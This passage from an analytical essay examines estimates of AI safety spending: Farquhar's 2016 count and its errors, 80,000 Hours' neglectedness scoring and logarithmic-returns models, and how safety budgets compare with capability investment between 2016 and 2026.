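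Farquhar's estimate of the growth in spending is much less reliable than his estimate of its size. His total rose by $3.28 million between 2015 and 2016, but more than four fifths of that increase comes from his assumptions. The 33 FLI grants account for $1.81 million because he assumed that they began only in 2016, and his guesses about the working hours of a handful of people at the three companies account for another $0.90 million. If one counts FLI's grants when they were awarded, spending fell by more than half in 2016 instead of doubling.

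The actual timing of the spending was probably somewhere between what the two rules assume. Kumar reported that most of the projects were due to start by September 2015, so some researchers must have been spending money that autumn. Moving a tenth of the value of the 33 grants from 2016 to 2015 would change the totals to about $3.8 million for 2015 and $6.1 million for 2016, an increase of about 60%.

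The total depends more on how much of OpenAI is counted than on what its researchers cost. OpenAI spent $11.24 million in 2016, according to the tax return in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and Farquhar counted 4% of that as safety work. OpenAI was set up to do AI research in general, so its founding aim of making AI benefit humanity would be a weak reason to count its whole budget. Doing so would put the field at $17.3 million. Even if a third of the budget went to safety, the total would be about $9.9 million.

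### Mistakes and inconsistencies

The post forecasts 2017 spending at $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million in the heading over a pie chart. Most of the difference comes from CFAR, whose plans for the year were not yet public. Farquhar left CFAR out of the table but assumed in the charts that it would spend $1 million. About $0.4 million of the difference remains unexplained.

Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not checked with the new centres how fast they could hire. The forecast also omits FLI's next round of grants and a centre that Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, was about to open. He saw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, because the grants supporting FHI and FLI's researchers were due to end that year.

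Farquhar's treatment of CFAR also makes the years hard to compare. CFAR spent $920,000 in 2015, but he entered nothing for it that year and only its FLI instalment of about $40,000 for 2016. He then entered $1 million for 2017, which makes the field appear to grow by almost that amount, although much of the change is in what he counted. If he had included CFAR's whole budget from the start, the total for 2015 would have been about $4.2 million. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Farquhar described as the main long-standing strategy group apart from FHI, also has zeros for 2014 and 2015 and first appears when its FLI grant begins. CSER has no row of its own.

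Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. His data table has 45 rows but only 33 different names, because several organisations appear more than once, including Stanford with four rows and MIRI and Carnegie Mellon University with three each. When the Centre for Effective Altruism cross-posted the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for the list of 50. Farquhar may have known of more groups than he could find budgets for. The figure of 50 makes the field sound more established than it was, since most of the rows were individual research projects that FLI had started funding in a single round.

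The labels for ethics and outreach appear to be swapped in the summary table. The four ethics rows in the data add up to $0.17 million for 2016 and $1.10 million for 2017, which are the summary's figures for outreach, and the outreach rows add up to its figures for ethics. So the forecast rise of about $0.9 million that the table shows under outreach was in ethics, mostly at new centres in Cambridge and at Carnegie Mellon. The swap does not affect the total.

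A more important error affects one of Farquhar's conclusions. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016 and that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. In his own table, strategy spending grew by 61% that year, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million. Total non-technical spending, which also includes ethics, outreach and rationality training, slightly more than doubled, while technical spending slightly less than doubled. His conclusion is still right for 2014 to 2016 as a whole, when the non-technical share fell from 46% to 29%. But the share fell only in 2015, when MIRI expanded and the first company researchers appeared, and it rose slightly in 2016.

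### What the count leaves out

Farquhar meant to exclude verification and transparency research that people did for other reasons, but in practice being in FLI's programme was often enough for a project to count. He included two $200,000 grants at Carnegie Mellon, one to Manuela Veloso for making AI systems explain their decisions and one to André Platzer for faster verification of machines under AI control. He probably would not have counted the same research if a government science agency had paid for it.

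This makes the count a reasonable guide to the community of people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Farquhar claimed only that the data represented that community "moderately-well". The count is a rather uncertain lower limit for spending on research that might help to make AI safe, because the excluded academic work could be larger than everything he counted.

The categories were also imprecise. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, dealt with AI systems that people can switch off without the system learning to resist. MIRI partly supported the work. The cost of this technical research was therefore spread over three of Farquhar's rows, and FHI's share counted as strategy because he put all of FHI under that heading.

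### Researchers who moved to companies

Farquhar warned that when researchers moved to DeepMind or OpenAI, their cost could rise about tenfold, which made the field seem to grow more than it had. He acknowledged in a footnote that a researcher might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the higher spending would fairly measure the gain.

How much such a move inflated the count depends on where the researcher started. Paul Christiano's FLI grant at Berkeley adds less than $20,000 to 2016, while a full-time researcher at OpenAI adds $300,000, about sixteen times as much. But MIRI had seven technical research staff on a budget of $1.75 million, or $250,000 each including overheads. Moving from MIRI to DeepMind would therefore have increased a researcher's contribution to the total by only about a fifth. Farquhar's example of a tenfold increase fits a researcher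 on a small grant much better than one at an established institute.

At Farquhar's rate per researcher, the three companies together had the equivalent of about five full-time safety researchers. Even if each researcher had cost only $100,000, the total for 2016 would have been about $5.5 million. The moves therefore cannot have inflated the size of the field in 2016 by much more than $1 million. They had a larger effect on growth, since company spending in his table rose from nothing in 2014 to nearly a quarter of the total in 2016.

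### Early uses of the figures

Andrew Critch, the researcher whose map of organisations Gaensbauer had used, added up the figures in Farquhar's database. In *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, he put current spending on preparing for human-level AI at about $9 million a year, of which $5 million went to technical research in 24 projects and $4 million to related efforts in another 20. His total is close to Farquhar's forecast for 2017 and well above the estimate for 2016, so he was already presenting a loose forecast as current spending.

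Critch compared the $9 million with a world economy of about $75 trillion, and argued that devoting even a thousandth of humanity's effort to a change of such importance would not be unreasonable. He also called Farquhar's definition of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "much more liberal" than his own, so by his standard the figure was even lower. A computer scientist working on verification could have objected that the same database left out most of the relevant research.

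Later writers used Farquhar's count as a starting point for their own. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* begins its review of past work with his estimates and treats them as a first approximation to improve with grant data.

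## 80,000 Hours' figure of $10 million and the step from spending to priority

80,000 Hours had a scoring system for choosing between causes such as AI safety, malaria and nuclear security, a choice nobody could make from Critch's comparison with the world economy. In 2017 Robert Wiblin applied the system in the organisation's profile of AI risk, which the website American Security Today also published.

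| Factor | Score | Wiblin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 of 16 | a 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | "$10m of annual funding" |
| Solvability | 4 of 8 | doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

The $10 million is a round number. In the profile's text, Wiblin put spending at $9 million for 2017 and $3 million for 2015. These figures are close to Farquhar's forecast of $9.09 million for 2017 and his estimate of $3.28 million for 2015. Wiblin also thought fewer than 100 people were working on the problem, and he placed it in the top tier of problems 80,000 Hours recommended.

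Wiblin took the small budget as a reason to expect quick progress early on, and used it to support advice that was mostly about careers. He wrote that the field had a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, so people able to do the research could help most by doing it. He still thought it reasonable to earn money and donate it, because some groups, such as MIRI, had trouble getting academic grants.

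### How the rubric turns dollars into points

80,000 Hours first published its scoring framework in April 2016. The rubric for neglectedness runs from 12 points for an almost empty field to 0 for a very crowded one.

| Score | Annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or less |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
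| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

Each tenfold rise in spending lowers the score by two points, and each doubling lowers it by about 0.6. For amounts between the rows, the score is 22 − 2 log₁₀(annual spending in dollars). Another column counts a cause's active supporters. When the columns disagree, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest score, because the column that gives it covers most of the resources. Wiblin's two counts, $10 million and just under 100 people, both give a score of about 8.

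The uncertainties in Farquhar's count hardly matter on such a coarse scale. His $6.56 million for 2016 scores 8.4. Recording FLI's grants in the year they were awarded lowers the total to $4.25 million and raises the score to 8.7. Adding OpenAI's whole budget brings the total to $17.3 million and the score to 7.5. 80,000 Hours considers the choice between two problems a close call when their total scores differ by 3 points or less.

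Scale and solvability are scored in the same way. On the scale rubric, removing a 10% risk of extinction scores 16 points and removing a 1% risk scores 14, so Wiblin's 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3%. On the solvability rubric, a problem scores 8 points if doubling direct effort is expected to solve all of it, 6 if it is expected to solve 10%, and 4 if it is expected to solve 1%. Because every score is a logarithm, adding the three scores amounts to multiplying the three quantities.

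Wiblin's scores add up to 27. By 80,000 Hours' conversion table, one more person working on a problem with that score reduces existential risk by about 0.0003%, or three chances in a million. The result is the same if we assume that 100 more people would remove 1% of a 3% risk, which is 0.03 percentage points in total, or 0.0003 per person. 80,000 Hours calls these absolute figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

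Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 80,000 Hours rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, the lowest-rated of its ten areas. Neglectedness alone could account for that gap. The framework puts spending on global health at about $300 billion a year, which is beyond the bottom of the neglectedness rubric and at least eight points behind a $10 million field, a difference equivalent to a factor of at least 10,000.

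80,000 Hours thinks the real differences between problems are smaller than its scores suggest, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health as a whole. Farquhar defined AI safety narrowly, so comparing his total with all the world's spending on global health favours AI safety.

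### The logarithmic model

The rubric measures spending, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar would achieve. Getting from one to the other takes an assumption about how progress depends on money. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If x is the total amount of resources and B the good they do, then

B(x) = k ln x, and the value of the next dollar is dB/dx = k/x.

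The constant k represents how important the problem is and how easy it is to make progress on it. Doubling the resources always adds the same benefit, k ln 2, whether the field starts with $1 million or $1 billion. If two fields have the same k and one has 1/100 as much money, the next dollar does 100 times as much good there. If the better-funded field instead has a k 100 times as large, the next dollar does equal good in both.

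Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a theoretical argument for this curve in an essay on FHI's website. Suppose a field contains ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally useful to solve. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before it but costs ten times as much, so benefits grow with the logarithm of spending.

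The result holds only if the problems' difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their usefulness, and if no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Researchers don't need to know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which people work on every problem at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit fell by a factor of about 1.4, instead of the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns imply. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He suspected that the difference came mostly from the model running out of problems, whereas in real fields more work usually raises more questions.

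AI safety may not meet the condition about single discoveries, because one reliable method of controlling very capable systems could be worth more than everything else in the field. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommended a model of a single problem of unknown difficulty. The examples in Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay on that model include producing a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Suppose the cost of a solution is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion, and the first $10 million has not produced one. Doubling the total to $20 million then brings a 5% chance of success, and so does the next doubling. The expected payoff therefore grows logarithmically with spending, even though the actual payoff comes all at once.

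### The field in 2016 and 2026

80,000 Hours now counts about 1,000 people working in AI alignment and control, which implies total spending of $100 million to $300 million in 2026, depending on the cost assumed per person. The table applies the logarithmic model, with k held constant, to those totals and to the estimate of around $50 million for 2020 in 80,000 Hours' later profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*.

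| Annual spending | Neglectedness score | Value of the next dollar (2016 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $6.56 million (2016) | 8.4 | 100 |
| $10 million (Wiblin's figure) | 8.0 | 66 |
| $50 million (2020) | 6.6 | 13 |
| $100 million (2026, low) | 6.0 | 7 |
| $300 million (2026, high) | 5.0 | 2 |

On this model, a dollar did between 15 and 46 times as much good in 2016 as one does in 2026. The field's overall score has fallen much less than this ratio suggests. Its neglectedness score is now 5 or 6, down from the 8 Wiblin gave it. But the later profile put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within 100 years at around 10%, which raises the score for scale from 15 to 16. If solvability is still 4, the total for 2026 is 25 or 26, compared with 27 in 2017.

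That drop is too small to matter by 80,000 Hours' standard. The organisation is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their scores differ by at least 4 points. Spending would have to rise a hundredfold from Wiblin's figure, to $1 billion a year, for AI safety to lose 4 points on neglectedness alone.

The model also implies that important problems should have large budgets. A group of donors would do the most good by giving each field a sum proportional to its k, because k/x would then be the same in every field. In *Is AI safety still neglected*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk and returns are logarithmic, it should receive ten times the resources. Whether a field is neglected therefore depends on its budget relative to its k, so a field with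 several hundred million dollars can be neglected and one with $1 million can have too much.

### Whether the first dollars do the most good

Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety in 2016 was near its beginning. Returns might rise at first. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, suggests this could happen because people can specialise as a field grows, and because universities may start teaching a subject only after it passes a certain size.

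Another post there, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, explains why a field could get stuck at that stage. A company with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until returns stop rising. A research field has no similar way to attract money, because donors may never find out that their next dollar would do more than the last.

80,000 Hours is unsure whether returns increase even at this stage, because early work on a problem provides information about it. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas.

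FLI's 2015 grants offer some support for increasing returns, because many of them paid less per year than one graduate student costs. A project that cannot afford one full-time person may achieve much less than half of what a project twice its size would. An extra dollar could then have had its greatest effect when the field was spending $20 million or $50 million. The model's weakest result is the claim that a dollar in 2016 did at least 15 times as much as one does now. Comparisons between AI safety today and fields that spend billions do not depend on that claim.

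The essay *Against neglectedness* makes a different objection, based on problems that produce almost no benefit until somebody completes the last step. It includes "friendly AI" among them, in case any flaw in a system's goals would still lead to disaster. The essay argues that if a solution takes a fixed number of hours, every hour contributes equally, no matter how many hours other people have already put in. But nobody knows the number of hours. If it could vary by several orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt's argument about unknown difficulty applies, and early work again has the higher expected value per dollar. The essay's conclusion would hold for a project that requires a known amount of work, such as building a large telescope.

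### Why other funders stayed away

A field may also be small because little can be done in it. Few institutes are devoted to preventing ageing, partly because, as 80,000 Hours notes, many scientists believe it would be very hard.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* puts this objection in mathematical form. A cause that already receives r dollars has an impact of (P + u) ln r, where P is a donor's estimate of its importance and tractability and u is whatever that estimate misses. The next dollar adds (P + u)/r. If other funders chose their causes at random, u would average zero, and the donor could expect P/r. But if they know something the donor does not, they will give more to causes where u is high, so a low r is evidence that u is low.

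If two causes look equally good to a donor, but one receives $100 million a year and the other $1 million, the simple rule implies that a dollar does 100 times as much good in the smaller cause. If the larger cause is in fact ten times as promising, and its funders knew that, the advantage shrinks to a factor of ten. If all funders shared the donor's values and had moved their money to wherever it did the most good, the next dollar would do equal good in either cause, and the donor could learn nothing from the difference in spending.

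80,000 Hours replies that society's ways of doing good are far from efficient. People may ignore a problem because they do not value what is at stake, and the organisation thinks society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations. Someone who cares about a thing ten times as much as the average person can expect working on it to do about ten times as much good by their own standards. The post's anonymous-looking funders matter less in such a case, and the post itself recommends looking for causes that other people undervalue instead of ones that simply have little money.

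In 2016 the evidence, including Open Philanthropy's interviews with AI researchers, pointed more to inattention than to informed rejection. But Wiblin also listed some informed sceptics. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people too gradually for any one actor to become dominant, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could predict so far ahead. Wiblin also conceded that nobody knew how hard the problem was. Someone who agreed with the sceptics would lower the scores for scale and solvability, and if those scores fell far enough, the field's small budget could not make up for it.

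### The shape of the curve

In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) distinguishes the amount of money a cause receives from the quality of the opportunities still open to a new donor. Only the quality of the opportunities matters in itself, but people tend to use the amount of money because it is easier to measure. Translating one into the other is difficult because curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape.

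The results depend heavily on the curve. If the value of the next dollar were inversely proportional to the square root of spending, a field 100 times smaller would offer 10 times as much per dollar instead of 100. A dollar in 2016 would then have done four to seven times as much as one in 2026, instead of 15 to 46 times. *Against neglectedness* argues that returns should fall more slowly in large problems, because they contain more easy tasks. It gives the example that creating a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease.

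Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gives evidence for logarithmic returns from drug approvals, how production costs fall with experience, quality of life and the history of research. Drug development was a large industry long before AI safety had a hundred researchers, so the evidence is a better guide to mature fields than to new ones.

The curve also cannot hold at every level of spending. Going from $6.56 million to $300 million takes five and a half doublings. If each removed 1% of the remaining risk, as Wiblin's solvability score implies, that growth would have removed about 5% of it. Reaching about $75 trillion a year, the size of the whole world economy, would take 23 doublings and remove only a fifth of the risk. Few people would accept that as a forecast. The 1% is a guess about the next doubling and is little guide to the tenth.

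In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours accepted that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but said they do not reverse the order. It added that its overall judgement already put the two closer together than the scores did.

### Money that had not arrived yet

The rubric uses one year's spending, but a research problem also benefits from money spent in other years. Donny Feng treats low expected future attention as a separate reason to favour neglected causes. If others are unlikely to take up a cause later, they are less likely to duplicate what a donor pays for now.

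That reason was weak for AI safety in 2017. By Wiblin's figures, spending had tripled in two years, and he expected more large funders to arrive. If spending grew steadily from $6.56 million in 2016 to $300 million in 2026, it would total about $930 million over those years. If only that total mattered, and not the order of the work, a dollar given in 2016 would be worth k divided by $930 million, about 1/140 of what the calculation from one year's spending implies. That would lower the rubric score by more than four points, far more than any of the disputes over Farquhar's count would change it.

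The order does matter to some extent. Wiblin argued that a solution might need a series of insights, each building on the last, and that early work could set up the institutions and community that later researchers would need. Early grants may also have helped attract the later money, and so caused some of the growth. The value of a dollar in 2016 therefore lies somewhere between the two calculations, depending on how much of the early work later researchers could have done just as well. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle future spending, and suggests considering both current resources and where they are heading.

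Funding and the number of researchers can also grow at different rates. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If benefits are logarithmic in that product, the value of an additional researcher or dollar depends only on how much of that same resource the field already has. A large increase in donations would then make further donations less useful, but it wouldn't reduce the value of becoming a researcher.

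### Counting neglect twice

People often judge a problem to be tractable because nobody has yet picked off its easy parts. If they then award it points for neglectedness as well, they count the same advantage twice. 80,000 Hours' definitions avoid this when assessors follow them strictly:

good done per dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ dollar)

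The three terms are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability measures the effect of a percentage increase in resources, so the size of the existing budget affects only neglectedness. Before 2017, 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it announced that it would instead estimate the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve.

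*Against neglectedness* objects that the middle quantities cancel, leaving only good done per dollar, and that the percentage increase is undefined for a problem with no resources. 80,000 Hours deliberately splits good done per dollar into quantities that cancel, because it is hard to estimate directly and the parts are easier to judge separately. In practice, 80,000 Hours avoids the undefined case by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

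Strict definitions do not guarantee careful scoring. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* noticed that 80,000 Hours gave nearly the same solvability score to every problem, so much of the difference between problems' total scores comes from neglectedness. The post argues that if other funders are at all well informed, small fields should on average score lower on solvability. Wiblin's profile shows a slight form of the same problem. He presented the field's recent research results, his main evidence that progress was possible, as what one would expect when so few people had worked on the problem. If that expectation had also raised his solvability score from 2 to 4, the small budget would have added two extra points to AI safety's total, as much as a tenfold difference in spending would.

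## The comparison with investment in AI capabilities

Much of what made the claim that AI safety was neglected persuasive in 2016 was the comparison with spending on building AI, which 80,000 Hours' formula does not include. Capability investment is money for making AI systems more powerful, or for building and running them, and the gap between it and safety spending depends heavily on which of these one counts.

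AI startups raised about $5 billion in equity funding in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Farquhar's estimate for technical safety work that year is $4.66 million, so startups raised about $1,070 for every dollar that went to technical safety. The AI Impacts page also lists $194.9 million for the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, the part of the US National Science Foundation most relevant to AI, which is only about 42 times Farquhar's estimate.

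### Measures of the money going into AI in 2016

AI Impacts took the $5 billion figure from CB Insights, a firm that tracks startup funding, without checking it. The total covers more than 550 companies with AI as a core part of their products, many of which applied existing techniques in another business. The largest deal of the year was a $300 million round for Gett, an Israeli ride-hailing app that used AI to dispatch cars. That deal was 64 times all technical safety spending, and most of the money probably did little to make AI more capable.

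AI Impacts seems to have understated how fast this funding was growing. It gives around 50% a year, based on a rise of more than eightfold between 2012 and 2016, but an eightfold rise over four years is about 68% a year. CB Insights puts the growth in 2016 alone at about 60%. By Farquhar's count, technical safety spending grew even faster, which would have narrowed the gap from its 2015 ratio of about 1,330 to 1. However, much of that growth comes from how he dated FLI's grants.

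The NSF figure also covers more than AI. The division has three programmes, and only one of them, Robust Intelligence, is directly about AI. If that programme received a third of the division's money, as in an older estimate quoted by AI Impacts, it had about $65 million, or 14 times technical safety spending. The NSF was also only one of several public funders. All US agencies together, including the Defense Department, spent about $1 billion on AI research in 2016, according to Federal News Network.

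Government plans are a much poorer guide to investment in AI capabilities. AI Impacts lists a Pentagon proposal to request $12–15 billion for AI weapons technology, at least twelve times what all US agencies combined spent on AI research that year. It also lists a Chinese plan for a $15 billion AI market, which is a sales target, not a research budget.

AI Impacts acknowledged that it had no data on private funding apart from equity deals, so it did not count what large companies spent on their own research. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that investment in AI totalled $26–39 billion in 2016, three times as much as in 2013. Most of it was internal research and development at companies such as Amazon, Baidu and Google.

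Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on the field, puts corporate investment in AI at $33.8 billion for 2016. That is in the middle of McKinsey's range, but only by coincidence, because the Index counts deals (private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings) and leaves out companies' spending on their own research.

| What went into AI in 2016 | Amount | Dollars per dollar of technical safety work |
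|---|---|---|
| NSF's Robust Intelligence programme (assumed share) | $65 million | 14 |
| NSF's whole division | $195 million | 42 |
| All US government AI research | about $1 billion | 215 |
| Equity deals with AI startups (CB Insights) | $5 billion | 1,070 |
| Investment including internal research (McKinsey) | $26–39 billion | 5,600–8,400 |
| Corporate deals of all kinds (Stanford HAI) | $33.8 billion | 7,300 |

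The highest ratio is about 600 times the lowest. Reasonable changes to Farquhar's assumptions move his estimate of technical safety spending only between about $3.4 million and $8.9 million, so the ratio depends far more on what that spending is compared with than on any error in his count.

### Safety's share of two laboratories' budgets

A comparison within one organisation avoids much of this trouble because both figures measure the same kind of spending. DeepMind's administrative spending rose from £54 million in 2015 to £164 million in 2016, according to City AM's *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. This spending made up nearly all of the company's costs. Quartz reported revenue of £40.2 million and a loss of £123.5 million, which imply total costs of about £163.7 million.

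DeepMind's spending of £164 million was about $215 million at Quartz's exchange rate. Farquhar's estimate of $1.0 million for safety at DeepMind is less than 0.5% of that, and the lower figure of $400,000 is about 0.2%. OpenAI spent a higher share on safety, about 4%, but had a much smaller budget. Together the two companies spent about $226 million, of which roughly $1.45 million, or 0.6%, went to safety.

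Even the comparison least open to exaggeration supports the 2016 claim that AI safety was neglected. It gives a ratio of about 155 to 1, far lower than 1,070 to 1. It also leaves out Google Brain and Facebook, whose AI research budgets were not public.

### Share deals, research budgets and data centres

The same dollar can be counted in several measures of AI investment. An investor buys new shares in OpenAI, OpenAI uses the money to rent computers from Microsoft, and Microsoft spends that income on another data centre. Someone who adds up share deals, laboratories' costs and data-centre construction will count that dollar three times. The overlap is large. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put OpenAI's costs for 2025 at $34 billion, citing audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Close to half of that went to Microsoft.

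Share deals mainly show what investors expect. A company may take years to spend what it raises, and when one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and may not fund any new work. Acquisitions made up $214 billion of the $582 billion in corporate investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

Deal totals also rise and fall with the financial markets. They fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. A safety budget that stayed flat over those two years would have seemed to grow substantially relative to capabilities investment, while the release of ChatGPT was setting off a race to build larger models.

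Research budgets are the closest measure of the effort to make AI more capable. They cover staff, experiments and the computing used to train new models. They also cover any safety research a company does, and that part should be counted as safety spending instead.

Data-centre spending is the largest of these sums and the least like a research budget. It pays for buildings and chips that last for years, and much of the time the chips are used to answer customers' requests. Comparing one year's construction spending with one year's safety salaries therefore means comparing investment in long-lived assets with a running cost.

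### The ratio in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, expect to spend as much as $828 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Some of this is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined forecasts of the first four companies at $720–740 billion. In October, Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries, an amount equal to CB Insights' total for investment in all AI startups in 2016.

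Deals have also grown, with the average private investment in an AI company reaching $66.5 million in 2025, about ten times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2016. Total private investment was $345 billion. Stanford HAI warns that figures like this understate China's spending because they leave out state-backed funds. The largest category, at $143 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so it could include startups that work on safety.

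OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, according to data from the research group Epoch AI cited by Stanford HAI. Research and development accounted for about half of OpenAI's total and $4.1 billion of Anthropic's, or around $12 billion between them. Most of the rest went to running models for users.

Anthropic's research budget has since grown quickly. The trade publication R&D World put it at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, a pace of $19.5 billion a year and more than Merck or Eli Lilly spent on research. Research is only part of Anthropic's costs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss, so the company's operating costs exceeded $17 billion that quarter.

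80,000 Hours' count of about 1,000 people working on AI safety implies safety spending of $100–300 million in 2026. The table compares the other sums with that range.

| What goes into AI now | Amount | Dollars per dollar of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | about $12 billion | 40–120 |
| Anthropic's research budget, 2026 (first half doubled) | $19.5 billion | 65–195 |
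| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $345 billion | 1,150–3,450 |
| Corporate deals of all kinds, 2025 | $582 billion | 1,940–5,820 |
| Capital spending by five companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 2,760–8,280 |

Research spending at one or two leading companies is therefore now between 40 and 200 times spending on AI safety, while AI investment or infrastructure spending is between about 1,000 and 8,000 times as large. Including research at Google, Meta and the Chinese developers could well raise the research ratio to several hundred to one.

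The safety estimate is also incomplete because it probably omits much of the computing that company safety teams use. If safety spending were actually $1 billion, the research ratios in the table would fall to between 12 to 1 and 20 to 1. No plausible estimate of safety spending would bring the infrastructure ratio below several hundred to one.

### Whether safety has kept pace

Technical safety spending has grown between 21 and 64 times since 2016, or 36–52% a year, based on Farquhar's estimate of $4.66 million and the range for 2026. Corporate investment in AI grew 17 times between 2016 and 2025, or about 37% a year. Safety spending has therefore roughly kept up with AI investment in general, and may have outgrown it. It has certainly grown faster than the US government's spending on AI research, which rose from about $1 billion in 2016 to roughly $3 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure comes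 from SCSP (2024), an American technology policy group.

The leading laboratories have grown faster than any of these. DeepMind and OpenAI together spent about $226 million in total in 2016. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent 55 times as much on research computing alone, which is growth of about 56% a year. The 2025 figure excludes researchers' salaries and all of DeepMind's budget, so the real increase was larger.

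The tax returns of OpenAI's non-profit do not show OpenAI's full growth, because it moved most of its work into a for-profit company in 2019. The returns, in ProPublica's database, show expenses rising from $11.2 million in 2016 to $51.5 million in 2018, then dropping to $3.3 million in 2019. For 2024, they show only $7.8 million. OpenAI's reported costs of $34 billion for 2025 are about 3,000 times its spending in 2016, but 2016 was its first full year, so that multiple is a poor measure of growth across the industry.

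Infrastructure spending has also outpaced safety spending recently. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald says is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. If they meet their forecasts, their annual capital spending will have nearly tripled in two years. Safety budgets would have had to grow by more than 70% a year to match that.

On balance, spending on AI safety has kept pace with AI investment in general since 2016, but it has probably grown more slowly than research spending at the companies building the most capable systems. The second comparison is more relevant to the danger that concerns AI safety researchers, but its starting figure covers only two laboratories.

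### Proposals for a fixed share

In an October 2023 paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* in May 2024, in which they estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Also in October 2023, Bengio and other Western and Chinese scientists made a similar request of AI developers in a joint statement after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England.

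If a company spent a third of its research budget on safety, safety would receive half as much as its other research. The research budget excludes data centres that serve customers. For OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, a third of research computing alone comes to about $4 billion, nearly fourteen times the upper estimate for the whole safety field in 2026. Unless that estimate misses billions of dollars of computing, the two companies spend far less than a third of their research budgets on safety, narrowly defined.

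Companies could get closer to the proposed share if "safety and ethical use" were defined broadly. The phrase might include content filters, protection against hackers and routine reliability testing, all of which a company would pay for anyway. The proposal had no accounting rules, so a company could raise its share considerably by reclassifying work it already does.

If applied to the US government's $3 billion, the proposal would mean about $1 billion a year for safety, several times the current estimate for the field. Government spending on AI has fallen short even of targets that were not specific to safety. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence set a goal of $32 billion a year for all AI research. Three years later, as SCSP noted, the country was spending less than a tenth of that.

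In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

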